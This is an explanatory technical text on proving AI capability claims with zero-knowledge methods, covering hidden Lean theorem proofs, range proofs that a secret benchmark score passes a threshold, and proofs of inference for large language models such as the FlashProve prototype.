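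This is much weaker than proving that "no prompt makes the model do X". A PANDA proof covers only inputs close to one image, while the claim about prompts covers everything that anyone might type into a model thousands of times larger. PANDA also can't certify every robust network, so a network it fails to certify may still be robust.

Rounding errors can make such a certificate false. Zero-knowledge systems calculate with whole numbers, so the prover has to scale and round the network's decimals. Suppose an upper bound is the sum of 1,000 terms of 0.304 each, and the network is robust if the total stays below 302. The true total is 304, but if the prover rounds each term to 0.30, the total is 300 and the certificate passes. The proof is valid for the rounded numbers, but it doesn't show that the original network is robust.

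*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in earlier protocols and fixes it with sound interval analysis, in which errors can only push upper bounds up and lower bounds down. In the example, each term becomes 0.31 and the total 310, so the prover can't certify the network. The method rejects some true claims but doesn't accept false ones.

Zhong and colleagues rely on experiments instead. They report that PANDA certified every case that CROWN had certified. But they tested PANDA only on those cases, so the experiments could not show whether it would certify a case that CROWN would reject. They leave a provable guarantee to future work and suggest that the Azkaban method might provide one.

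### A hidden proof of a theorem

Mathematical proofs fit the NP condition especially well, because mathematicians already have programs that check them. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described how a person could convince others that a theorem is true, and that they know a proof, without revealing anything else about the proof. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses the Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time, as its example. Someone with a proof could rewrite it in a formal language and answer the experts' challenges, and the experts would learn nothing about the proof itself except an upper limit on its length.

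Suppose that the laboratory's model has proved a theorem and the laboratory wants the credit without showing the method. It can write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, write the claim as

∃ p, typecheck(T, p) = true

This means that there is a proof p that Lean's checker accepts for the theorem T. The theorem is public and the proof is the witness. Their macroLean system works like this:

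1. The prover exports the Lean proof to a file, along with every definition and earlier result that it depends on.
2. It runs an existing Lean checker on the file inside a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a proof that it ran a given program correctly.
3. It turns this into a zk-SNARK of about 4 kilobytes.
4. The verifier checks the zk-SNARK together with hashes that identify the checker, the theorem and the hidden file.

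The hash of the checker prevents the laboratory from using a doctored checker, and the hash of the theorem prevents it from proving an easier theorem than the one it announced.

For the rule n + m = m + n, the zk-SNARK took 957 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check. Lean checks the proof in 2.6 milliseconds, so secrecy is the only reason to use the zk-SNARK. The last step took most of the 957 seconds and should take about as long for a harder theorem. Without that step, macroLean needed 120 seconds, but its output was over a thousand times larger and not zero-knowledge.

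Laufer and colleagues earlier designed circuits by hand for part of Lean's logic. With 4.5 minutes per theorem on an eight-core machine, their system, zkPi, could handle 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only 14.1 per cent of those in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Some of the rest needed more computing power, and others used features of Lean that zkPi doesn't support. A new research result may depend on hundreds of mathlib theorems, so it would probably be harder for zkPi to handle than most of the theorems in these libraries.

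The regulator still has to read the theorem carefully, because a slightly wrong definition can make an impressive statement trivial. It also has to know which axioms the checker accepts. If the laboratory could add its own, it could assume the theorem in the hidden file. Wang and colleagues warn that a bug in a checker could let a bogus proof through. A mathematician might notice the error if the proof were published, but nobody outside the laboratory can inspect a hidden proof.

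Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof of this kind shows only that p exists and that the laboratory has it. Most people would want to know whether the AI wrote p, but a mathematician employed by the laboratory could have written it. Hiding p also prevents outsiders from comparing it with the existing literature. People could trace Axiom Math's proof to earlier work only because they could see it.

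The laboratory could also claim that its committed model produced p in response to a prompt. Proving claims about a model's outputs takes a lot of computation, and even if it didn't, the hidden prompt might contain the whole argument or its one difficult idea, or the laboratory might have trained the model on the proof beforehand. To rule out both, it would have to publish the prompt and commit to the weights before anyone chose the theorem.

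The file also doesn't show how much time and computation the model used. It is the same whether the model found the proof in an hour on the first attempt or after a month of failures on thousands of processors. The file doesn't show how much people helped, either. A mathematician who read the failed attempts and suggested what to try next may have contributed more than the model did. A complete numbered log of the runs would help with both questions.

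### From a result to an ability

A laboratory can have a result without being able to produce others like it. For example, it can multiply 89 by 97 and then announce that it knows the factors of 8,633, which takes no skill at factoring. Correct factors are much better evidence of that skill if the regulator chooses the number.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *Proving Computational Ability*, made this idea precise. For each public input x, they take a relation Rₓ, which pairs problems with their correct solutions, and a distribution Dₓ, which says how to draw a problem at random. A test proves the ability to solve Rₓ under Dₓ, with error κ(x), if it meets two conditions:

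- Non-triviality: there is a prover that passes the test every time.
- Validity: there is a program, called the extractor, that can use any prover who passes with a probability p(x) greater than κ(x) to solve problems drawn from Dₓ. On average it takes at most |x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)) steps, where |x| is the length of x and c is a constant.

The extractor gives "can solve" an exact meaning, and nobody has to run it. Anyone who passes the test would also work as a component in a machine that solves such problems. By the formula, the machine gets slower as the prover's pass rate falls toward κ(x). An ordinary proof of knowledge is the special case in which the only problem is x itself.

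In Bellare and Goldreich's simplest example, the verifier sends a random string and asks the prover to invert a one-way function on it. They show that this test proves, with an error of zero, the ability to invert the function, but only in a weak sense. The extractor may try many random strings until it finds one the prover can invert. A prover who can invert just 1 per cent of strings therefore counts as able, though the extractor needs roughly a hundred times the effort.

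They also define a strong ability, for which the extractor has to solve the specific problem it is given. In their test, the verifier sends 2n random n-bit strings and the prover must invert all of them. Anyone who passes with reasonable frequency must be able to invert at least about half of all strings, and so can almost certainly invert at least one in any fresh batch of 2n. Similar arithmetic applies to exams, where a model that solves half of all problems of some kind has about a one-in-a-million chance of solving 20 in a row.

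Such a proof applies only to the agreed distribution of problems. Success on random school algebra is weak evidence of ability in research mathematics, so the laboratory and the regulator have to settle in advance how the regulator will draw the problems. A computer also has to be able to check the answers, which excludes tasks that only a person or a physical experiment can judge. And the test doesn't show where the ability comes from. Bellare and Goldreich mention that a prover might invert the function with enormous computing power or with a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes it easy. Similarly, a laboratory might pass the test with a remarkable model or by having human experts solve the problems.

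### When the verifier gets the answers

Another drawback of the test is that the prover solves the verifier's problems for free. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (Phan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could abuse this. The owner of a quantum computer can factor a large number sent by the verifier to prove that the machine does what ordinary computers can't. But a dishonest verifier can take the number from somebody's RSA public key and use the factors to read that person's encrypted messages.

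The prover could keep the factors secret and send a zero-knowledge proof that it knows them. Phan and colleagues note that this works for factoring but not for some other tests, in which only the verifier knows the exact statement a correct answer must satisfy. Their more general remedy is for the verifier to prove, in zero knowledge, that it already knows the solution. The prover's answer then gives the verifier no new information, and the verifier's proof doesn't reveal the solution to the prover.

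Goldreich and colleagues had used the same idea in the test of whether two networks are different. A dishonest verifier could send a third network and learn which of the two it matches. So the verifier must first show that it knows how to get its network by shuffling one of the original two.

A customer might submit its own unsolved problems to an AI laboratory as a "test" and keep the solutions. A zero-knowledge reply would protect the solutions but could still reveal something valuable. For example, a customer who asks for a proof of a conjecture would learn that the conjecture is true, even from a perfect zero-knowledge proof.

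The verifier could instead use only problems it has already solved, as the First Proof mathematicians did. This makes it hard to show that a model can go beyond what people know. For some kinds of problem, the verifier can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but nobody has a comparable method for producing deep theorems.

### Yampolskiy's proposal

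Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, imagined a lone inventor who has built a human-level AI and wants the credit, but fears that governments or companies will steal the AI. He proposed a test with so many tasks requiring human-level intelligence that everyone in the world working together could not finish it in time. For example, 7 billion people could not do 50 billion hours of work by hand in one hour. One such test is to label and describe 100 billion random images in two minutes. Human graders then check a random sample.

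Sampling is an efficient way to check so much work. If 1 per cent of the descriptions are bad, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. There is also too much work for the room full of experts to check.

But the test is not zero-knowledge in the technical sense, because it hides the system's design but reveals its outputs. Yampolskiy welcomes the labelled data that even failed attempts would produce, but an inventor might object, since a rival could train a copy on it. The test also requires an extraordinary amount of hardware. The system must describe 100 billion images in two minutes, or more than 800 million a second, so a real human-level AI on a single computer would fail. Yampolskiy assumes that the inventor can always move the software to faster machines, which would be hard for the "garage inventors" he has in mind. Describing images is also weaker evidence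 of general intelligence than it was in 2012. AI models now do it routinely, and few people conclude from this alone that the models have human-level intelligence.

The idea is more useful on a smaller scale. A regulator could send the laboratory 1,000 fresh theorems that the regulator can already prove, and allow an hour, which is too short for human mathematicians to help with more than a few. The laboratory would commit to its Lean proofs within the hour and make the zero-knowledge proofs afterwards, since macroLean takes about 15 minutes for even a simple one. The regulator would learn nothing new about the theorems, but could conclude that the laboratory has access to a machine that proves theorems of this kind. That machine might be a publicly available model, so to show that it is the secret one, the laboratory would also have to prove that the committed weights produced the Lean proofs.

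## How can a score be shown to pass a threshold without being revealed?

A salted hash fixes a score, but nobody can do arithmetic on it. Pedersen commitments allow subtraction, so if the threshold is 70, the regulator can turn a commitment to 83 into a commitment to 83 − 70. The laboratory then only has to show that the result isn't negative. It can do this with a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two public limits.

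### Pedersen commitments

The laboratory commits to its score s by publishing

C = sG + rH

G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, and r is a random secret number that acts as a salt. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number by repeatedly adding the point to itself, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover x from xG. The multiples of a point repeat after q steps, where q is a prime number of roughly 10⁷⁷.

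The commitment hides the score perfectly. For every possible score, exactly one value of r gives C, so no amount of computing can distinguish 83 from 65. Binding is weaker, because it depends on the laboratory not knowing what multiple of H the point G is. If the laboratory could open C both as 83 with the number r and as 65 with the number r′, then 18G would equal (r′ − r)H, which would reveal that multiple. Anyone who secretly chose H as a multiple of G would already know the relation and could open a commitment as any score. Maxwell's *Confidential Transactions*, a design for hiding the amounts in Bitcoin payments, therefore derives H from a hash of G. A large quantum computer could still work out the relation. Old scores would stay secret, but a laboratory with such a machine could open its old commitments as any score.

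Because the commitments add up, the regulator can calculate two new ones without the laboratory's help:

C − 70G = (s − 70)G + rH

100G − C = (100 − s)G − rH

The first commitment is to the gap between the score and the threshold, and the second is to the gap between the score and the maximum. The laboratory must show that each gap fits in seven bits, meaning that it is a whole number from 0 to 127. A negative gap would wrap around the cycle to a number too large to fit.

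| Score | Score − 70 | 100 − score | Do both fit in seven bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 13 | 17 | Yes |
| 65 | −5, which becomes q − 5 | 35 | No |
| 104 | 34 | −4, which becomes q − 4 | No |

The first check alone would accept any value from 70 to 197. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), gives the same pair of checks for any interval. If the score has decimals, the two sides can first multiply the score and the limits by ten or a hundred to make them whole numbers.

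The laboratory and the regulator should also agree on the number of bits beforehand. If the laboratory used the shortest proof that worked, it would use four bits for the gap of 13, and the regulator could infer that the score is at most 85.

Wrapping round is a practical danger in cryptocurrencies, where range proofs are common. In Maxwell's example, someone spends two bitcoins and receives outputs of 7 and −5. The outputs add up to the two bitcoins spent, so the transaction balances, and the spender throws away the −5 and keeps the 7.

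### Proving the gap bit by bit

In binary, 13 is 0001101, or 8 + 4 + 1. The laboratory commits to each of the seven bits separately and chooses the random numbers so that

C₀ + 2C₁ + 4C₂ + 8C₃ + 16C₄ + 32C₅ + 64C₆ = C − 70G

The regulator checks this sum itself. It also needs to know that each commitment holds a 0 or a 1, since otherwise a laboratory with a score of 65 could put −5 in the first commitment and 0 in the rest.

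If a bit is 0, its commitment Cᵢ is a plain multiple of H. If the bit is 1, then Cᵢ − G is. For any other number, the laboratory can't name the multiple for either point without breaking the binding property. It therefore has to prove that it knows the multiple for one of the two points without saying which. The starting point is Schnorr's protocol, which proves knowledge of x for a single point P = xH:

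1. The laboratory picks a random number w and sends A = wH.
2. The regulator sends a random number e.
3. The laboratory sends z = w + ex.
4. The regulator checks that zH = A + eP.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, using a cycle of length 11. With x = 7, w = 3 and e = 5, the answer is z = w + ex = 38, which is 5 modulo 11, so zH = 5H. A + eP is 3H + 35H = 38H, which is also 5H.

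Someone who knew e in advance could cheat by picking z first and sending A = zH − eP. The proof that a bit is 0 or 1 uses this trick. The laboratory runs the protocol for Cᵢ and Cᵢ − G together, and splits the regulator's e into two parts, one for each run. It can fake one run by choosing that run's part in advance, but then e fixes the other part, and the laboratory must answer that one honestly. The regulator can't tell which run was faked, so it doesn't learn the bit.

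As with map colouring, a hash can replace the regulator's random numbers. The hash has to cover the whole statement, including the commitment and the range. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, warn that a prover can otherwise prove false statements. The hash should also cover the names of the laboratory and the test, or a rival could copy the commitment and proof and present them as its own.

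### Bulletproofs

Proving each bit separately makes the proof long. Gopalakrishna's simple version takes 7.1 kilobytes for an eight-bit number, and Maxwell's much better optimised one takes 2,564 bytes for a 32-bit number. Bünz and colleagues' Bulletproofs system takes 480 bytes for eight bits and 608 bytes for 32. Its proofs contain 2 log₂ n + 9 elements of 32 bytes each, where n is the number of bits, so doubling n adds only 64 bytes. The number of bits must be a power of two, so the seven bits in the example become eight.

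Bulletproofs replace the separate proofs with one proof about two lists of numbers. One list holds the bits, and the other holds each bit minus 1. If an entry in the first list is really a bit, its product with the matching entry in the second is zero. The verifier supplies random weights, which are used to combine these checks with the check that the bits add up to the right number. The result is a single equation about an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If any of the checks fails, the combined equation has only a negligible chance of holding.

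The laboratory adds random masks to the lists so that they don't reveal the bits. It could now send both lists, but that would take a lot of space, so it folds them instead. It cuts each list in half and combines the halves using a random number x from the verifier:

a′ = x·a(left) + x⁻¹·a(right)

b′ = x⁻¹·b(left) + x·b(right)

The inner product of the short lists equals the inner product of the long lists plus two cross terms, one multiplied by x² and the other by x⁻². The laboratory has to commit to the cross terms before it learns x, so it can't adjust them to hide an error. Three folds reduce eight entries to one, and each fold adds two points to the proof. One proof can also cover several numbers, so the two gaps in the example need 544 bytes in a single proof instead of 960 in two separate ones.

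Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* page notes that Bulletproofs need no trusted setup but are slower to check than SNARKs. That is true for long computations, but a range proof is short, and Bulletproofs can be faster for it. Christ and colleagues made a 32-bit Bulletproof in 6.3 milliseconds and checked it in 1.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, Groth16, a popular general-purpose zk-SNARK, took over 30 milliseconds to make the equivalent proof and 4 milliseconds to check it, though the proof was only 192 bytes long.

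Both systems are fast enough for a single score. A laboratory that already uses a zk-SNARK to prove the test run can add the comparison with 70 to the same proof.

### Claims as fixed numerical tests

General proof systems can check any quick computation, so the hidden score can be more complex than a count of right answers. But the two sides have to agree in advance on how to compute the score and what limits it must meet. Many familiar claims about AI have to be reworked before they can be checked this way.

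"Expert level" doesn't specify a score. The laboratory could instead claim that its model scores at least 62 on 100 given questions, where 62 is the median score of 20 virologists who had the same time and reference books. A range proof can then show that the model's score is at least 62. People must still judge whether those virologists and questions justify the word "expert". Gopalakrishna makes the same point about company rules, such as one requiring messages to be suitable for a client. A system can record the inputs and output of such a judgement, but it can't prove that the judgement was right.

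Pass@k, a common measure for programming tasks, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes 20 attempts at a task and three succeed, its pass@1 is 15 per cent. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the attempts, and 6,188 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 60 per cent. A proof that the hidden result is "at least 50 per cent" therefore can't be interpreted unless the public statement includes k. The statement should also include the total number of attempts and the method of averaging over tasks. The calculation is easy to prove with whole numbers. To show that pass@5 is at least 60 per cent, the laboratory proves that 10 × (15,504 − 6,188) is at least 6 × 15,504.

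A claim about a confidence interval can sometimes be proved as an ordinary threshold on the score. The simplest 95 per cent interval for s right answers out of 100 extends 1.96 × √(s(100 − s)/100) points on either side of s. The lower end is 69.9 for a score of 78 and 71.0 for a score of 79. The whole interval therefore lies above 70 exactly when the score is at least 79, which the laboratory can prove with the method above. If the number of questions is also secret, the proof has to include the formula. The formula accounts only for random variation in which questions were chosen.

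A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators usually estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Finding the best curve takes many steps, but the laboratory can do this outside the proof. The proof only has to check that two sums, both zero at the best fit, are close enough to zero, and that the curve crosses 50 per cent at, say, eight hours or more. The list of tasks and human times has to be public, or at least fixed by a commitment, because otherwise the laboratory could inflate the horizon by relabelling two-hour tasks as eight-hour tasks.

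Ratings also depend on other players. In the Elo system, which comes from chess and also ranks AI models, a player rated R is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)) against an opponent rated R′. After the game, the player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With K = 32, a model rated 1,400 gains 24 points by beating one rated 1,600 but only 16 by beating an equal. To prove that a hidden rating is at least 1,500, the laboratory therefore needs a fixed record of games, the opponents' ratings, the starting rating and K.

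*Hidden Elo* (Budzys, Liu and Michalas, 2026) describes such a system for matching players in online games. The service updates each player's rating in encrypted form. A separate key holder decrypts the new rating, tells the player and signs the player's commitment to it. The player can then prove to the service that the rating lies within a certain rank. The service and the other players do not learn the exact rating, but the key holder does. The paper also mentions that players who choose their own opponents can pick the games likely to earn them the most points. A laboratory could do the same with rival models, so somebody else should choose the opponents.

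### Comparing two secret scores

A laboratory can prove that its new model beats its old one by at least ten points while keeping both scores secret. It subtracts the old score's commitment and 10G from the new score's commitment, then proves that the result commits to a number that isn't negative. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for exposing contradictory claims in supply chains, uses the same method to show that a company shipped more goods than it received.

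Two companies that want to know whose secret score is higher have to compute the answer together. Anyone can subtract one company's commitment from the other's to get a commitment to the difference between the scores, but a company would have to know that difference to make the range proof, and it could then calculate its rival's score from its own. Secure two-party computation lets the companies exchange encrypted messages that reveal which score is higher and nothing else. Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without saying how much they have.

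Each company also has to prove that the score it enters is the one in its commitment. Otherwise the rival could enter 80 and learn whether the laboratory's score is above 80. Even in an honest comparison, the companies learn more than the public does, because a rival that loses with 78 learns that the laboratory scored at least 79. The rival can also refuse to take part, especially if it expects to lose.

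Bünz and colleagues describe a protocol in which several parties make one joint range proof without showing each other their numbers. The proof shows that each number lies in a public range, but not which number is larger. If the laboratory scored at least 80 and its rival scored at most 79, each can prove this separately, which shows that the laboratory scored higher without a joint computation. But the companies would first have to find a threshold that separates their scores, and everyone who sees the proofs learns which side of it each score is on.

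### Repeated threshold questions

A single range proof reveals only whether the score passes one threshold, but a verifier that can keep asking can find the exact score by halving the possibilities each time. Take the score of 83 again:

1. Is it at least 50? Yes, so it is between 50 and 100.
2. At least 75? Yes, so 75 to 100.
3. At least 88? No, so 75 to 87.
4. At least 81? Yes, so 81 to 87.
5. At least 84? No, so 81 to 83.
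6. At least 82? Yes, so 82 or 83.
7. At least 83? Yes.

Seven well-chosen threshold questions are always enough to identify one of 101 possible scores, since 2⁷ is 128. If the laboratory has already announced that it passed 70, five more are enough. The score leaks even if each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because the statements being proved reveal it.

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs make it easy to show that a hidden score passes a threshold. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a general scheme in which one commitment supports any number of later proofs about the same secret. According to Christ and colleagues, the first range proof was part of a protocol for releasing a secret one bit at a time.

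Fixing a short list of thresholds for everyone before the test, such as 50, 70 and 90, limits how much the proofs reveal. If the score is 75, all the verifiers together can learn only that it lies between 70 and 89. Limiting each customer to one question doesn't help, because customers can share their answers. Refusing to answer doesn't help much either, because a laboratory that proves every threshold it has passed and stays silent about the others reveals nearly as much as one that answers "no".

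### The source-integrity gap

A laboratory whose model scored 65 can commit to 83 and still produce a valid range proof, because 83 is 13 above the threshold of 70 and 17 below the upper limit of 100. The proof shows only that the laboratory knows a number between 70 and 100 that fits the commitment, not that the model earned that score. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources the proofs require.

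His own system is for AI agents that work for the same company. In the main example, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's order is below a $10 million limit without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. On one ordinary virtual processor, a 32-bit proof for a single range took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. Proving that the order is below the limit takes two range proofs, as in the example of the scores, so a complete proof would take about twice as long to make.

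The simplest remedy is for whoever measured the score to sign the commitment. An independent tester could mark the model's answers and sign a commitment to the score, and the laboratory could then prove to its customers that the score passes a threshold. If everyone trusts the tester, a plain hash function is enough, as Christ and colleagues explain. For a score of 83, the tester hashes a random number 83 times, signs the result and gives the random number to the laboratory. To prove a score of at least 70, the laboratory reveals the value after 13 hashes. The customer hashes this another 70 times and compares the result with the signed value. To pass this check with a score of 65, the laboratory would have to run the hash function backwards, which is computationally infeasible.

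Gopalakrishna's other remedy uses trusted hardware. A program in a sealed area of a processor reads the number from its source and makes the commitment. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the program and includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and the request. The range proof includes a hash of that signed statement. These links prevent a cheat from combining a genuine statement from one occasion with a genuine proof from another. The company also keeps a signed list of the programs that may make such commitments.

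So far Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a software stand-in for the hardware, and anyone can work out the stand-in's master key. The tests show that the parts fit together and that the system rejects mismatched ones, but they don't show whether it is secure against an owner who attacks the machine. He has not yet measured the time and cost on real hardware.

Real hardware would also solve only part of the problem, because it can certify which program made the commitment but not that the program received the right data. Gopalakrishna addresses this by giving the sealed program an encrypted connection directly to the source, so that the computer around it can't alter the data on the way. This works for a trading system with an official record of every order, but a model's test score has no such record until somebody runs the test. A sealed marking program could correctly award 83 points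 to answers that a biologist had written. The laboratory therefore also has to prove that the committed model produced the answers, which takes far more computing than a range proof.

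## How is a test run on a secret model proved, and what does it cost?

To show that its committed model wrote the answers, the laboratory needs a proof of inference (running a trained model), which shows that the model computed a given output from a given input. The laboratory makes one for every question, proves that it marked the answers correctly, and combines the results into one statement about the score. Researchers first did this from start to finish in 2024, on very small models. In November 2026 Anthropic published a system that makes proofs of inference for a model with 400 billion parameters, at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model.

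### From weights to a proved answer

The laboratory first commits to the weights, and many systems use a polynomial commitment for this. The laboratory treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, commits to that polynomial, and can later prove its value at any point the verifier picks. Two different polynomials with 400 billion coefficients agree at fewer than 400 billion points. If the verifier picks one of 10³⁸ points at random, the chance that two different polynomials agree there is less than one in 10²⁶. An ordinary hash is awkward here because the proof would have to include the hashing of hundreds of gigabytes to show that the weights in the calculation match it.

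The prover next turns the model's decimals into whole numbers by multiplying them by a scale and rounding. If the scale is 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95 and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 36,480, is on a scale of 256 × 256, so the prover divides it by 256 and rounds down. It supplies the result, 142, and the remainder, 128. The proof shows that 142 × 256 + 128 = 36,480 and uses a range proof, like the one for a score, to show that the remainder lies between 0 and 255.

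Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large matrices, and there is a quick way to check a product. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the laboratory says that A times B is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and does three small multiplications:

B × (1, 10) = (65, 87)

A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)

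C × (1, 10) = (239, 543)

The last two lines agree, so C passes. If the laboratory had changed the 50 to 51, the last line would end in 553. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

Here the verifier can't do even the short check, because it can't see the weights. The sum-check protocol solves this by reducing a claim about a huge sum of products to claims about single values of the committed polynomials, which the laboratory can then prove. The reduction takes a series of rounds, and the verifier supplies a fresh random number in each. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sum-check with lookup arguments, which handle the nonlinear functions between the multiplications. Both sides agree on a public table of inputs and outputs for each function, and the laboratory proves that every pair it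 used is in the table.

At the end of the calculation, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. If the rule is to choose the highest-scoring token, the prover has to show that no other token scored higher than the chosen one.

An answer usually has many tokens, and the model generates each one from all the text before it. South and colleagues made a separate proof for each token. They pointed out that the laboratory can run the model normally first and prove all the tokens in parallel afterwards, because the finished transcript contains the model's input at each step. Gailly and colleagues prove that the finished sequence is correct instead of proving the whole process of generating it. This is possible because a language model can process a finished text in one pass and compute its scores for the next token at every position. The proof then checks the tokens in the answer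 against those scores.

### Marking and adding up

The simplest way to mark the test, according to South and colleagues, is for the laboratory to give the regulator the outputs with their proofs and let the regulator mark them. They note that this takes little computing, but it exposes all the outputs.

If the outputs have to stay secret, a proof must cover the marking too. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, where the program compares one letter with the answer key. It is much harder for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, because the proof must also cover running the code the model writes and checking what it does. If a second language model marks the answers, the laboratory needs proofs of inference for that model as well.

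The last step is a proof about proofs. A program does the following:

1. It checks the proof for each question and confirms that all of them use the same commitment to the weights.
2. It confirms that each question on the agreed list appears exactly once.
3. It marks the answers and adds up the marks.
4. It accepts if the total is 70 or more.

The laboratory then proves that this program accepted, without revealing the answers or the total. Cryptographers call this recursion. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses it within a single run to combine proofs for the parts of a DeepSeek model.

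### Rounding, reproducibility and random choice

AI companies normally run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every step to a fixed number of significant digits. The final result can therefore depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them can change with the number of requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as one reason commercial models can answer the same question differently even when set to always choose the most probable token. *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking models that run on other people's computers, describes exact reproducibility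 across different hardware as an unsolved problem.

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so an integer version of the model is reproducible, but it is a slightly different model from the floating-point one. In an example from Anthropic's work, the floating-point model's answer gives a boiling time of seven minutes and the integer model's gives eight. If the two versions produced different tokens at only one position in 100, just 3 per cent of 360-token answers would match throughout.

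The laboratory should therefore run the test on the integer model from the start. The proof then covers the integer model's score, not the original's. This hardly matters if the laboratory wants to show that it has a dangerous capability, since it has the integer model too. It matters more if the laboratory wants to show a low score, because the rounding may have damaged the model and the original might score higher.

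Random choice causes a different problem. Companies usually choose each token at random, using the probabilities the model has computed, so a token with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30 per cent of the time. A proof that the model could have produced an answer would then show very little about its ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that does no better than chance gives the right letter a quarter of the time, so the laboratory could rerun it until it got the right answer, which would take four runs on average, and keep only that one.

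The two sides can prevent this by fixing the random numbers. After the laboratory has committed to the weights, the regulator sends a random number, and everyone computes

seed = SHA-256(regulator's number, question number, token position)

The seed determines which token the model must choose at that position. The proof must also cover this step, including the exact probabilities, which makes it longer. Always choosing the top-scoring token is simpler, but the model may not perform best that way, and repeated attempts at a question are pointless because they all produce the same output.

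### Small models first

South and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure in 2024 with a toolkit called ezkl. It converts a model from a common file format into a circuit, so it can handle many kinds of model, from linear regressions to small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An image classifier with about 20,000 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof. For nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and checking it took 2.7 seconds. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key, and South and colleagues found that its size was their main limitation. This nanoGPT model is far too small to answer the questions in a real capability test, but proving its one-token answers to 1,000 of them would take 32 days at that speed.

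ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues published in the same year, also covers training. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for any computable fact about the data or the model, such as whether the training set contains a certain copyrighted image, and the developer answers with a proof. The system worked for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. A claim about a test score doesn't require a proof of training, because the score depends only on the finished weights.

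### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype from its Frontier Red Team and researchers at institutions including EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published. The proof hides these weights just as it would hide secret ones, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture.

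Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Every second layer has many alternative versions, called experts, and a small network called the router selects which to use for each token. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that each of these layers runs one of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses. Only about 17 billion parameters are therefore active for any token. FlashProve proves the active experts' calculations and that the router chose correctly, without revealing its choice. It keeps the weights in main memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough if the computer has about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

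Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A single proof for a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds. Proving 24 requests together takes about 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each, because some of the work is shared. This is a rate of about 110 tokens a second. Batches of 64 requests raise the rate only to 123 tokens a second, and Razzaq adds that Anthropic considers this size unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

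Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The regulator needs no GPU and no copy of the weights.

VerInf, an earlier open-source system, took 14.3 hours to prove a run of 1,000 tokens on the same model. According to 智东西, the proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much less powerful than an H100, so hardware explains part of the difference in proving time. Proof size doesn't depend on the machine, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's.

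In a comparison on eight H100 GPUs, FlashProve still took about 72 times as long per GPU to produce a proof as vLLM, a popular program for running language models, took to read the same texts. At the heaviest load, it took 94 times as long. Reading is the faster part of running a model because the model can process all the tokens at once, while it has to write them one at a time. For a test with long answers, proving would probably take a smaller multiple of the original run's time.

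FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the question and the answer. It can prove only runs of an integer model that always chooses the top-scoring token. For the test on Maverick, the team converted a public version of the weights, already compressed to four bits each, to integers.

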